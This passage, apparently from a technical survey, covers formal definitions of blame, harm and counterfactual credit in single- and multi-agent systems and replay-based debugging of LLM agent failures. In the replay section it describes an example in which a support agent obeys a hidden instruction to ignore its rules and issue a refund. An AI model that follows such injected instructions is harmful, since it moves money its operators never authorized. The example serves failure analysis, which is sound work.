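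### What the agent could have known

Responsibility for an outcome differs from blame for it. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor whose patient dies from a drug. The doctor's responsibility may be 1, but perhaps the doctor is not to blame if they did not know the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure.

Chockler and Halpern therefore define *degree of blame* roughly as the responsibility an agent should expect to have, given what it knows before it acts. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One has live bullets and the others have blanks, but none of them knows who has which. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each had a one-in-ten chance of being the killer, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

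Chockler and Halpern add that what the agent *should* have known may matter more than what it did know. This seems the better standard for software agents, which can often check a fact easily. If an agent gets an ambiguous reply to a refund request and sends the refund again without looking at the account, its ignorance is a poor excuse, because looking might have shown whether the first refund went through.

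### Blame and the available alternatives

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out what else the agent could have done, although they think moral questions require it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, include it. Their *degree of blameworthiness* compares the agent's act a with an alternative a′:

δ · (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

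δ is how much more likely the bad outcome was under a than under a′, or 0 if it was no more likely. c is the cost of each act, which can include effort, time or danger. N sets how much cost matters as an excuse. It must be larger than the cost of any available act, and the larger it is, the less cost excuses. The evaluator does this calculation for every alternative and takes the highest result.

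**Acting when it was better to wait.** An agent installs an update on a busy server, which raises the chance of an outage from 5% to 30%. Waiting until night would have cost 20 more, and N is 100. δ is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, so the agent's blameworthiness is

0.25 × (100 − 20) / 100 = 0.20

**Waiting when it was better to act.** An agent notices that a server's disk is nearly full and does nothing, which leaves a 40% chance of an outage. Clearing old files would have cost 10 more and reduced the chance to 10%. δ is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, so the agent's blameworthiness is

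0.30 × (100 − 10) / 100 = 0.27

The idle agent is the more blameworthy of the two. Doing nothing is one of the available acts, with its own drawbacks and chance of a bad outcome.

Inaction can still be excusable when acting would require a great sacrifice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom's death depended entirely on Bob's choice, so δ is 1, but few people would blame Bob. If N is only slightly larger than the cost of Bob's life, his blameworthiness is close to 0.

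The choice of N is partly subjective. If N were 25 in the server examples, blameworthiness would fall to 0.05 for the update and 0.18 for the full disk. Blameworthiness also depends on which alternatives are considered. Suppose the agent with the update could have moved the customers to a spare server first, at an extra cost of 2, and kept the risk at 5%. Its blameworthiness would rise from 0.20 to 0.245, because it could have avoided the risk at lower cost.

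The comparison applies to one outcome at a time. In another example, six people will die unless the agent pulls a lever. If it does, five will still die, but the sixth will have only a 20% chance of dying. An agent that does not pull the lever is not blameworthy for the five deaths. If pulling it has no downside, the agent's blameworthiness for the sixth death is 0.8.

The formula uses only probabilities from before the act, so an agent that installs the update and happens to cause no outage is as blameworthy as one that installs it and causes an outage. This is sensible for judging a decision, but the customers who lost service need to know what the agent did to them. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that Friedenberg and Halpern extended blameworthiness to groups of cooperating agents.

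### Two definitions of harm

According to a widely held philosophical account, an act harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. This leaves open what the agent would have done instead. In 2022, two teams proposed formal definitions of harm, both of which require the evaluator to supply a default.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a *default action*, which replaces the agent's own action in the comparison. They define harm as

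E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))]

U is how good the outcome is for the person affected. E averages over whatever remains uncertain about the default outcome after the evaluator has seen the real one. Swapping the two utilities gives the *benefit*. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the expected utility of the agent's action minus that of the default.

In the customer records example, suppose each correct record is worth 1 and the default is not to run Agent B. B spoiled ten correct records, so the harm is 10. The nightly job would have made 25 of B's 30 repairs anyway, so the benefit is 5. This gives the net loss of 5 records described earlier.

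Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a *default utility* instead. This is roughly how well off the person could expect to be. An act harms someone if:

- the person ends up below the default utility, and
- the act caused this outcome rather than a better one, in Halpern and Pearl's sense.

*Quantifying Harm*, a companion paper by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), defines the amount of harm as the gap between the person's actual utility and the lower of the default utility and the utility of the better outcome. If several better outcomes were possible, the amount of harm is the largest such gap.

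Both teams apply their definitions to a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

| Option | Patients who survive | Harmed, Richens and colleagues | Harmed, Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
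| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues use "no treatment" as the default action. Treatment 1 then harms nobody, because anyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered without it, so it harms 10% of all patients.

Beckers and colleagues set the default utility to that of being cured and compare each option with all the others. They count every death from Treatment 2 as harm. Under Treatment 1, 20% of patients die, and Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of them, so Treatment 1 harms 16%. They don't give a figure for no treatment, but the 46% follows from their assumption that the effects are independent.

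Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor can avoid all harm by treating nobody. A doctor who only minimized harm would therefore prefer no treatment to Treatment 2, although Treatment 2 saves many more people. But Richens and colleagues subtract harm, multiplied by a weight λ, from expected utility, rather than minimizing harm alone. If survival is worth 1, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so no treatment scores higher only when λ is above 3. The objection still matters, because Richens and colleagues use values of λ as high as 100 in a different medical example.

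### Harm when the agent does nothing

The full-disk case shows how much the judgment depends on the default action. Suppose a working server is worth 1 and an outage is worth 0, and ignore any downside of clearing the files.

If the default is to do nothing, the idle agent causes no harm even if the server fails, because it took the default action and so the actual and default outcomes are the same. If the default is to clear the files, its expected harm is at least 0.30, and exactly 0.30 if clearing the files never causes an outage that doing nothing would have avoided.

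A default utility produces the same split. The agent did not harm users if they could expect nothing better than an outage, but if they could expect a working server, it harmed them whenever clearing the files would have prevented the outage. Calculating the blameworthiness of 0.27, however, did not require choosing a default.

Always comparing an agent's inaction with the most helpful thing it could have done leads to the *omission problem*, though it would be simpler. Richens and colleagues discuss a case in which Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. Bob would have been happier with them, so the philosophical account implies that Alice harmed him, although most people would say she merely failed to benefit him.

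Both teams solve the problem by choosing a suitable default action. If Alice has no obligation to Bob, the default is to keep the clubs, so keeping them does not harm him. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand them over, so keeping them does harm him. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tips. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters can expect one, but not in a country where they don't.

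### Does the default settle the question in advance?

Before applying the definition in each of these examples, somebody has to decide what Bob or the waiter was entitled to. Most of the moral judgement is therefore made in choosing the default.

Both teams accept this. Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage, because people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient through euthanasia can say exactly which default they disagree about. Richens and colleagues compare the choice to deciding whether a medical trial should test a drug against a placebo or another drug. They would use different defaults for a doctor who fails to give the treatment that guidelines require and a passer-by who doesn't treat the same patient, so only the doctor harms the patient, even though both did nothing and the patient died in each case.

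These replies are persuasive as a defence of the definitions, but they are little help to an evaluator who needs a verdict. The choice of default can change which action looks best. In *Quantifying Harm*, a patient can take a medicine that keeps them stable but doesn't cure them, or have an operation that will probably cure them but carries a small risk of death. The operation has the lower expected harm if the default is full health, but the medicine does if the default is the patient's current condition. An evaluator should therefore fix the default before looking at the results, and preferably report the harm under more than one default.

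Whether an action counts as a justified harm can depend as much on the list of possible actions as on the default. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and mildly injures its driver. The manufacturer had programmed only two options, doing nothing or hitting the fence, and doing nothing would have caused a worse injury. The driver argues that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. If those two options are the only ones considered, the car harmed him but can be defended because it prevented a worse injury. That defence fails if an alert is also considered and the driver is right that he could have avoided the obstacle.

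Each team also gives examples where the other's definition goes wrong. Beckers and colleagues point out that under Richens and colleagues' definition, the default action can never count as harmful. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, the treatment clearly harmed the patient, but the harm is zero if following the guidelines is the default. Richens and colleagues would make "no treatment" the default here. This gives the right answer, but shows how easily an evaluator can change the default to get the answer they expect.

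Richens and colleagues object that Beckers and colleagues count too much as harm. They imagine an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot the soldier if the officer does not. The soldier dies either way, but if the evaluator holds fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's inaction counts as harm.

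In another of their examples, a thief takes money from Bob and a kind colleague gives him the same amount. If Bob's default utility is what he had before, the thief did him no harm, because he ends up with the same amount. Richens and colleagues can still count the theft as harm by measuring only its direct effect on Bob, excluding the gift. Similarly, an office agent that wrongly deletes a file shouldn't get credit when an administrator restores it. However, Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which effects to count gives the evaluator another way to influence the result.

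### Training agents to avoid harm

An agent that maximizes expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. The λ penalty makes it less willing to do so. Richens and colleagues tested the penalty on a statistical model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, a schizophrenia drug, with a zero dose as the default. Setting λ to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. In the same model, a lower dose could reduce harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the average improvement in symptoms.

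Penalizing harm is different from penalizing risk. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, but the amount is very uncertain. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10 to whatever she would have earned. An assistant that penalizes variation in her return will never make the trade, because it does nothing to reduce that variation, and will instead shrink or even cancel her investment. An assistant that penalizes harm never lowers her expected return.

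Richens and colleagues also prove a more general result about objectives that depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. For any such objective, under fairly weak conditions, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that the action that scores best is needlessly harmful. Retraining the agent does not help, because the objective leaves out what would have happened under the default action. The proof does not establish how often such changes occur in practice.

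A penalty for harm requires an estimate of that missing outcome. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* penalizes an agent by β times its *harm rate* and gets this estimate from past records. For each recorded decision, it estimates the probability that the action left a person worse off than the reference action would have. It then trains an agent on the adjusted outcomes.

In a small example of the trade-off, four patients can each have surgery or medication at two points in time. Giving everyone surgery at both points produces the highest total outcome, 30, but medication would have been better for the patient in half the cases. Using surgery only at the first point lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate from one half to one quarter.

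The researchers then tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. The agent chose among four groups of drug combinations, one of which served as the reference.

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past treatment decisions | 3.345 | 38.3% |
| No penalty for harm | 6.063 | 26.8% |
| Penalty with β = 3 | 5.324 | 12.2% |
| Penalty with β = 7 | 5.095 | 6.5% |

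At the highest penalty, the harm rate fell by about three-quarters and the outcome fell by 16%. Both penalized policies still did much better than past treatment decisions on both measures. The harm rate counts how often patients do worse but not how much worse, although the researchers also describe a version that measures the size of the loss.

Each patient receives only one treatment at a time, so the records cannot show how that patient would have responded to another. To make these estimates, the researchers had to assume a value for the correlation between the two responses, which nobody can check from the records. They assumed zero correlation for the results in the table, and with β at 7 the harm rate stayed between 6.5% and 7.7% when they tried two other correlation values. They also had to assume that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and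 its result. The results are reasonable evidence that the method can reduce harm in exchange for worse outcomes but, given these assumptions and the use of synthetic patients, not that it would make real treatment safer.

The reference action always has a harm rate of zero, because its outcome cannot be worse than itself. A larger β therefore pushes the agent towards the reference. This is reasonable if the reference is good standard care. But if the reference is to do nothing and every treatment harms at least a few patients, the agent will learn to treat nobody when β is large enough.

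## Crediting one agent's action within a team

A default action is also useful for working out what each agent contributed to a shared result. In reinforcement learning, team members often share a single reward. If eight firefighting agents save a village, the one that put out the fire, the one that soaked ground a teammate had already soaked and the one that stood still all receive the same reward.

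As a team grows, each agent finds it harder to detect its own effect on the shared reward, because every other agent's action also changes that reward. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (Tumer and Wolpert, 2003) describes this as a poor signal-to-noise ratio. Rewarding each agent for its own visible work is not a safe alternative. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) notes that individual rewards often fail to encourage agents to make sacrifices for the team.

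### Replacing one agent's action

The *difference reward* is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if one agent had taken a default action instead:

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

G is the team's reward, a is the list of all agents' actions, a₋ᵢ is the same list without agent i, and cᵢ is agent i's default action. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), Wolpert and Tumer called an early version the "wonderful life utility" because it compares the real world with one in which the agent "had never existed".

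Suppose a fire will destroy ten cells of a map if nobody acts, and the team loses 1 point for each cell destroyed. Crew A saves four cells, crew B saves three others, and crew C does nothing. The fire destroys the remaining three cells, so under a shared reward each crew receives −3. Without A, the team's reward would have been −7, so A's difference reward is −3 − (−7) = 4. By the same calculation, B's is 3 and C's is 0.

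The second term does not depend on what agent i did, so as long as the others' actions stay the same, the agent can raise its difference reward only by raising the team's reward. This holds for any default action, but the choice of default affects the size of the credit, and Foerster and colleagues point out that a suitable default can be hard to find.

The default can also be the agent's absence. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares a team's result with the result after removing one agent. Like the earlier comparison with a no-agent world, this measures the value of having the agent rather than the value of one action.

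### Two crews on one burning cell

Now suppose crews A and B both wet the same burning cell, and either crew alone would have put it out and saved four cells.

| Who wets the cell | Cells destroyed | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both crews | 6 | −6 |
| Only A | 6 | −6 |
| Only B | 6 | −6 |
| Neither | 10 | −10 |

Together the crews saved four cells, but each crew's difference reward is −6 − (−6) = 0 because either crew alone would have saved all four. This is the earlier problem of two causes that are each sufficient.

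The difference reward of zero is reasonable for training, because either crew could leave without loss and perhaps do some good elsewhere. If both left, the cell would burn, but a crew that went back alone would earn 4, so learning agents have a chance to correct the mistake. The zero is misleading as a judgment of the crews, since a manager who dismissed every agent with a difference reward of zero would dismiss both and lose four cells.

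The *Shapley value*, from game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. A adds four cells if it comes first and none if it comes second, so its value is 2. B's value is also 2, and the two values add up to the four cells the agents saved. The drawback is the amount of calculation, since a team of eight can assemble in 40,320 orders.

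### Tasks that need several agents at once

Difference rewards can also be zero because too few agents are present. Suppose three rovers must observe a rock together for the team to earn 12. A rover that reaches the rock alone gets a difference reward of 0, because the team earns nothing with or without it. The rover gets no signal that it went to a promising place, and three rovers are unlikely to arrive together by chance.

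Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, responded by adding imagined copies of the agent instead of removing it:

D++(i, n) = (G(team plus n copies of agent i) − G(team)) / n

With one copy at the rock, the lone rover's reward is still 0. With two copies, it is (12 − 0) / 2 = 6, so the rover is rewarded for going to the rock before its partners have learned to. The agent keeps its ordinary difference reward whenever that is at least as large as the reward with a full set of copies.

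Imagined copies of an agent are less useful if the task needs different kinds of agent, since three rovers with cameras cannot do the work of one with a drill. *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* (Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, 2019) therefore lets agents learn which types of partner to imagine. In simulations with mixed rovers, this did over 40% better than imagining partners at random.

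D++ gives no credit to the two crews on one cell, because a third crew there would save nothing more. It also rewards an agent for what it might have achieved with help it did not get. That is useful in training, but it would inflate a report of what the agent accomplished.

### Comparing an action with the agent's usual behaviour

The *aristocrat utility* does not need a fixed default. It compares the agent's action with the average over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each one:

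AUᵢ = G(a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b) · G(a₋ᵢ, b)

Here πᵢ(b) is the probability that agent i takes action b. Suppose B is already wetting the main cell. A wets the same cell 50% of the time, puts out a smaller fire 30% of the time, and stands idle 20% of the time. Putting out the smaller fire saves one more cell. The average team reward is 0.5 × (−6) + 0.3 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−6) = −5.7.

| A's action | Team reward | Difference reward (default: idle) | Aristocrat utility |
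|---|---|---|---|
| Wet the main cell too | −6 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Put out the smaller fire | −5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Stand idle | −6 | 0 | −0.3 |

Both measures rank the actions the same way, because each subtracts a number that does not depend on which action A took. The aristocrat utility usefully marks duplicate work as worse than A's average. But it is a poor final grade, because an agent that always takes the same action scores 0 whether that action is excellent or terrible.

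Tumer and Wolpert tested these signals on a problem in which each agent decides whether to include one faulty measuring device in a group, so that the devices' errors cancel out. With 100 agents, those that learned from the shared reward did worse than a simple search, while those that learned from the aristocrat utility did best. With 1,000 agents, those using the aristocrat utility outperformed the search by a factor of about twenty.

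The aristocrat utility requires the team's reward for actions that the agent did not take. A simulator can supply it, at the cost of extra simulations for every agent. In 2017, Foerster and colleagues introduced a cheaper substitute, *counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients* (COMA). It uses a *critic*, a neural network that predicts the team's return, meaning its total future reward. COMA calculates credit from those predictions:

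Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b) · Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, b))

Q(s, a) is the return the critic predicts when the team takes actions a in state s. The critic takes the other agents' actions as input and produces one prediction for each action available to agent i. For eight agents with 20 actions each, it needs 20 outputs instead of one for each of the 25.6 billion possible joint actions.

COMA beat other methods of its kind in small battles from the computer game StarCraft. But Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) warned in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* that its critic is hard to train, partly because it learns from its own predictions, which keep changing. They calculated differences in the immediate reward instead. When they did not know the formula for that reward, they trained a network to estimate it, which is simpler than predicting total future reward. Their methods did significantly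 better than COMA and similar methods, particularly in larger teams.

A learned model must also be able to represent how agents' actions combine. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an exclusive-or game, in which the value of each agent's action depends on the other's. A model that summed a separate term for each agent explained 18% of the variation in reward. Adding terms for pairs of actions raised this to 64% and cut the mean squared error in the second agent's credit from 1.74 to 0.64.

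### Replaying a wildfire

Researchers usually judge a critic by how well it predicts the team's return or how well the agents it trains perform. Neither test checks whether the critic credits each agent's action correctly. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) presents FLARE, a simulator built to check this.

In FLARE, fire spreads partly at random across a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight it for up to 100 steps. At each step, every agent combines one of five moves with one of four suppression choices, such as wetting a cell or clearing a strip of ground, for 20 possible actions. The *burn score* is each cell's burning time, capped and averaged over the map, so lower is better.

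To credit an agent, the simulator replays a single step:

1. It saves the whole state, including the agents' positions and water, and the state of the random number generator.
2. It advances the fire one step with every agent's suppression in place.
3. It returns to the saved moment and advances the fire again with the same random draws, but without one agent's suppression.
4. It credits the agent with the extra burning in the second version.

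Moghaddasi calls the result *simulator credit*. It is a difference reward for one step, so two crews that treat the same cell the same way each get zero. A move gets no credit by itself, but the learning algorithm adds up later rewards, so an agent still benefits from moving towards the fire.

Using the same random draws for both versions makes the credit much less noisy. In a test on 32 saved moments under an earlier set of rules, separate draws made the variance of the credit 934 times larger. With separate draws, about 47% of the credits were negative, even though suppression in FLARE can never increase burning. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit with a single language-model search agent, where shared draws cut the share of credits with the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%.

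The choice of default mattered much less. Moghaddasi tried deleting only the agent's suppression, replacing its action with the same move without suppression, and making the agent stay where it was. All three defaults gave the same immediate credit in each of the 256 sampled cases.

Moghaddasi then trained teams with four different signals, using the same learning algorithm and eight random seeds for each signal. Every trained team fought the same 30 new fires. Each score below is the average of the middle four of the eight runs.

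| Signal | What each agent receives | Burn score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | The team's reward | 26.6% |
| Local reward | A count of the cells it treated in or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Simulator credit | The burning its suppression prevented in that step | 20.9% |
| Learned credit | The credit calculated by a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

Simulator credit beat both the shared reward and the local reward in all eight pairs of runs with the same seed. Its average lead over the shared reward was 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 3.7 to 7.7). The local reward is also specific to each agent, but it gives credit for duplicated work and for suppression that saves nothing. Simulator credit kept its advantage after two rule changes, which limited the ground crews' water and let them start a cleared strip from burned ground. With both changes, it scored 11.3%, compared with 21.2% for the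 shared reward. This is strong evidence that accurate credit helps, at least in this simulator.

Learned credit did no better than the shared reward. Four of its eight teams had stopped learning because their action scores had moved outside the range the algorithm allowed, but this probably doesn't explain the result. When Moghaddasi removed that limit and retrained them, the burn score was 27.3%, and learned credit did worse than the shared reward with every seed.

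### Good predictions and bad credit

To find out what was wrong with the critics, Moghaddasi evaluated the four critics whose teams had not stopped learning. For each agent at eight saved moments, the simulator ran each of the 20 actions through to the end of the fire 16 times. Averaging the results gave a measured credit for every action.

The critics predicted the team's return well, with an R² between 0.91 and 0.95 (1 would be perfect), but the credit they assigned was 9 to 16 times too large. With 64 replays per action, at moments earlier in the fire, it was 20 to 42 times too large. The ratio rises with more replays because random noise inflates the measured credit, so even these figures probably understate the error. In 19 to 47 of each critic's 64 cases, the critic assigned credit even though no action changed the outcome in any of the 16 replays.

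A critic can predict returns well and still get credit wrong, because returns vary far more than one action changes them. Suppose returns differ by 50 points from fire to fire, and one agent's choice changes the return by 0.1. A critic that is usually within 2 points will have a high R², but a 2-point error is 20 times as large as the effect of the agent's choice.

The critic also learns only from the outcome of the action taken, not from what the other 19 would have led to at that moment. Moghaddasi proves that fitting the observed returns therefore cannot determine the credit. Suppose the agent had a 25% chance of taking some action that it never tried in that situation. Raising the critic's prediction for that action by 8 leaves its predictions for every recorded action exactly as accurate, but it raises the average that COMA subtracts by 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the credit for the action taken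 falls by 2.

The proof assumes a critic that can assign any value to an action it has not seen. A real neural network generalizes from similar moments, which might make its estimates better or worse. Moghaddasi also supplied some of the missing outcomes by replaying untaken actions for one step and training the critic on the results. The burn score improved only from 27.3% to 26.9%, still worse than with the shared reward. Missing outcomes therefore probably don't fully explain the result, unless the critic needed replays longer than one step.

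The size of the credit also can't explain the poor training by itself. The learning algorithm rescales credit in each batch, so if every credit were exactly 20 times too large, the agents would learn the same thing. Whether the critic ranks an agent's actions correctly matters more, and the study leaves this unresolved. For one critic, Moghaddasi ran 256 replays per action, and the measured credit was still too noisy to establish the right order. The critics' rankings are suspicious, however, because they were almost identical for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, although the three do different jobs. Critics with no training also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for all three.

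Simulator credit, like stepwise inaction, looks only one step ahead, so an agent that clears a strip gets no credit if the strip stops the fire ten steps later. Moghaddasi suggests replaying several steps. The study also covers only one learning algorithm and one style of critic, so other critics might do better.

### Letting the default follow the agent

COMA averages over a list of possible actions, but a steering wheel can turn to any angle. Huang (2026), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, replaces the average with one action drawn at random from those the agent has taken before:

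Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, āᵢ))

āᵢ is the action drawn from the agent's stored experience. Nobody has to choose a default for each task, and the default changes as the agent learns. In a simulation with three cars, two of them mostly drove nearly straight during the first 100 training episodes. After 100,000 they had learned to veer slightly left around obstacles, and a slight left turn had become their most common default.

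With three cars and two obstacles, the collision rate was 0.07 with Huang's method and 0.99 with COMA. This comparison is unfair to COMA, which could choose only among five coarse manoeuvres while Huang's cars could steer freely. In a fairer test, every method had continuous steering, and Huang's still did best, including against a version with a fixed default of steering straight ahead. This suggests that the moving default helps, but Huang ran each experiment only three times. Averaging over 30 or more past actions worked worse than using one, which is puzzling because a larger sample would normally give a steadier estimate.

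A default based on the agent's own usual behavior is unsuitable for assigning blame, for much the same reason as the aristocrat utility. A driver who has always been reckless would be compared with their own reckless driving, and so would look no worse than usual.

### Separating an action from luck

FLARE can reuse the same random draws because it is a simulator. Outside a simulator, an evaluator has to estimate what the same luck would have produced after a different action. An ordinary *world model* predicts what happens next from the current state and an action. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) instead trains *counterfactual world models*, which also take in what really happened and predict how it would have changed under a different action. The paper compares this to editing a picture instead of generating one.

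In a team, much of an agent's luck comes from what its teammates do. Kim and colleagues tested this with a game in which each agent sees a number from −10 to 10 and tries to choose the same number. The team loses the sum of everyone's squared errors. Suppose one agent is off by 3 and the team loses 209. An ordinary world model would have to predict the teammates' errors from scratch, but a counterfactual model can use the observed total. The agent accounts for 3² = 9 of the loss, so the team would have lost 200 if that agent had chosen correctly.

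The counterfactual models were easier to learn than ordinary ones, even with many agents. With three alternatives per agent, a team of ten needs 31 runs of the game per update if it simulates every alternative, but only one if each agent has a counterfactual model. For the same number of real runs, agents trained with counterfactual models did better than those trained with any other method tested.

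Kim and colleagues also trained a single agent to play a game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. Over 15 training runs, the agent hit an average of 3.8% of obstacles with a counterfactual model and 7.9% with an ordinary one. The results with the ordinary model varied so much between runs that a few failures may explain most of the gap.

Holding luck fixed sometimes improves the comparison, and it works best when luck shifts the results of all actions by a similar amount, as colleagues' errors do in the number game. The comparison becomes less reliable if luck also changes which action is better. Kim and colleagues prove that, with one real run and three alternatives, holding luck fixed improves on independent simulations when the variation from luck alone is at least 3.8 times the variation in the actions' effects.

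Several accounts of how chance affects outcomes can fit the same records and still disagree about what would have happened on one occasion if an agent had acted differently. Kim and colleagues prove that any of these accounts gives the right training signal on average, provided its counterfactual predictions are exact. An evaluator asking whether one agent's action caused a particular loss cannot rely on that average, and needs either a simulator that can restore the situation at that moment or a good reason to prefer one account.

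## Finding the action that decided a run by replaying it

When an agent fails after dozens of steps, its developer has to decide which step to fix. The steps all share one result, and the transcript doesn't show which ones mattered.

The most visible step is often the wrong one to blame. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. Only the tool call moves money, so that step would stand out in a log of writes. But the call carries out a decision the agent had already made, so a developer who wants to prevent another wrong refund needs to know what led to that decision.

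### Why reading the transcript is not enough

The usual method is to have a language model read the transcript and name the decisive step. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests this on failed runs by teams of agents. Human annotators marked the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best early method named that step only 14.2% of the time. Scores have risen since. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) lists best published results of 28% on the benchmark's hand-crafted part and 52% on its algorithm-generated part.

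Some of the low scores are due to the labels. The annotators judged what a correction would have done, but nobody made the correction and reran the agents. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 of the labelled runs and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of those runs the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistakes, and in seven there was no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

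A high score can be just as misleading. Naagarajan and Streif collected failed runs on τ-bench and tried a rule that always names the last step. It was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of runs by Llama models, but only 15% of the time on runs by a Qwen model and 12% on the hand-crafted part of Who&When.

The rule of always naming the last step did well because of how Naagarajan and Streif label failures. They define the decisive step as the earliest write after which the correct actions can no longer reach the goal. An agent that simply gives up never makes such a write, so they mark the point where it gave up, which is usually the end of the run. They checked 596 failures by replay, and only 66 (11.1%) contained a write that put the goal out of reach. On those 66, the rule did little better than guessing.

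One model judge agreed with the labels on 41% of a set of airline failures. After Naagarajan and Streif told it to mark the point where the agent gave up, it agreed on 85%, although it had no new information about the runs. So models and labels disagree partly about what "decisive" means.

### Restoring the run and changing one step

Replay tests a suspected step instead of arguing about it:

1. Restore everything to the way it was just before the step.
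2. Replace the agent's action at that step.
3. Let the same agent continue on its own to the end.
4. Compare the result with what happens without the replacement.

The wildfire simulator FLARE did this for one step at a time and reused the same random draws in both versions. That is harder with a language-model agent, because its choices are partly random and changing one step can lead to completely different later actions. The developer usually has to let the agent continue several times and compare success rates.

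Shah's software, Causal Agent Replay, starts with the mildest replacement, in which the same model chooses the suspected step again. The software keeps all the earlier steps and lets the run continue from the new choice. If the outcome often changes, it was not yet settled before that step.

Choosing one step again also means choosing all the later ones again, which complicates the replay. Suppose the agent in the refund case follows the hidden instruction 60% of the time, and that only that decision affects the outcome.

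| Step chosen again | Wrong refunds | Change from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 60% | −40 points |
| Decide on the refund | 60% | −40 points |
| Call the refund tool | 100% | 0 |

The lookup seems to matter as much as the decision only because the agent decides again after every new lookup. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference. Here that step is the decision, because the refund is certain after it.

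Having the agent choose again can only expose mistakes that it sometimes avoids. If the agent followed the hidden instruction every time, every row in the table would be 100% and no step would stand out. The software can also force a particular action, change what a tool returned, edit the conversation so far or switch to another model. Deleting the hidden instruction from the conversation would reveal the problem even if the agent always followed it.

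### Sharing blame between steps

Sometimes a run fails only because two steps both went wrong. Shah uses the Shapley value to divide the blame among the steps, treating them as members of a team. A step counts as a member when the software keeps the agent's original choice instead of letting the agent choose again.

Shah tested this on an artificial process with three steps, in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published total implies that each of the two goes wrong 30% of the time when chosen again. The chance of a bad outcome is then:

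- 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% if the process chooses both steps again
- 30% if it keeps one of the original mistakes
- 100% if it keeps both

Keeping the first mistake adds 21 percentage points if the agent makes a fresh choice at the second step, and 70 points if the second mistake stays. The average is 45.5 points, and the same calculation gives 45.5 for the second mistake, so together they account for the whole rise from 9% to 100%. Shah's software estimated 44 and 45 points for the two mistakes, and close to zero for the third step, which has no effect. Testing the steps one at a time would have credited 91 points to the first mistake and 70 to the second, for a total of 161 points, far more than the actual rise of 91.

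These shares add up to the total effect, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility. But the evidence for the method is still limited. Shah validated it only on artificial processes with known answers, which shows that the calculation works but not that it finds the right step in a real agent's run. The demonstrations used mock tools because rerunning a real refund tool would pay the customer again.

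### When a lucky rerun blames an innocent step

CausalFlow, the system by Bonagiri and colleagues, uses a simpler rule. A language model reads about the failure and proposes K small corrections to a step. The step's *causal responsibility score* is

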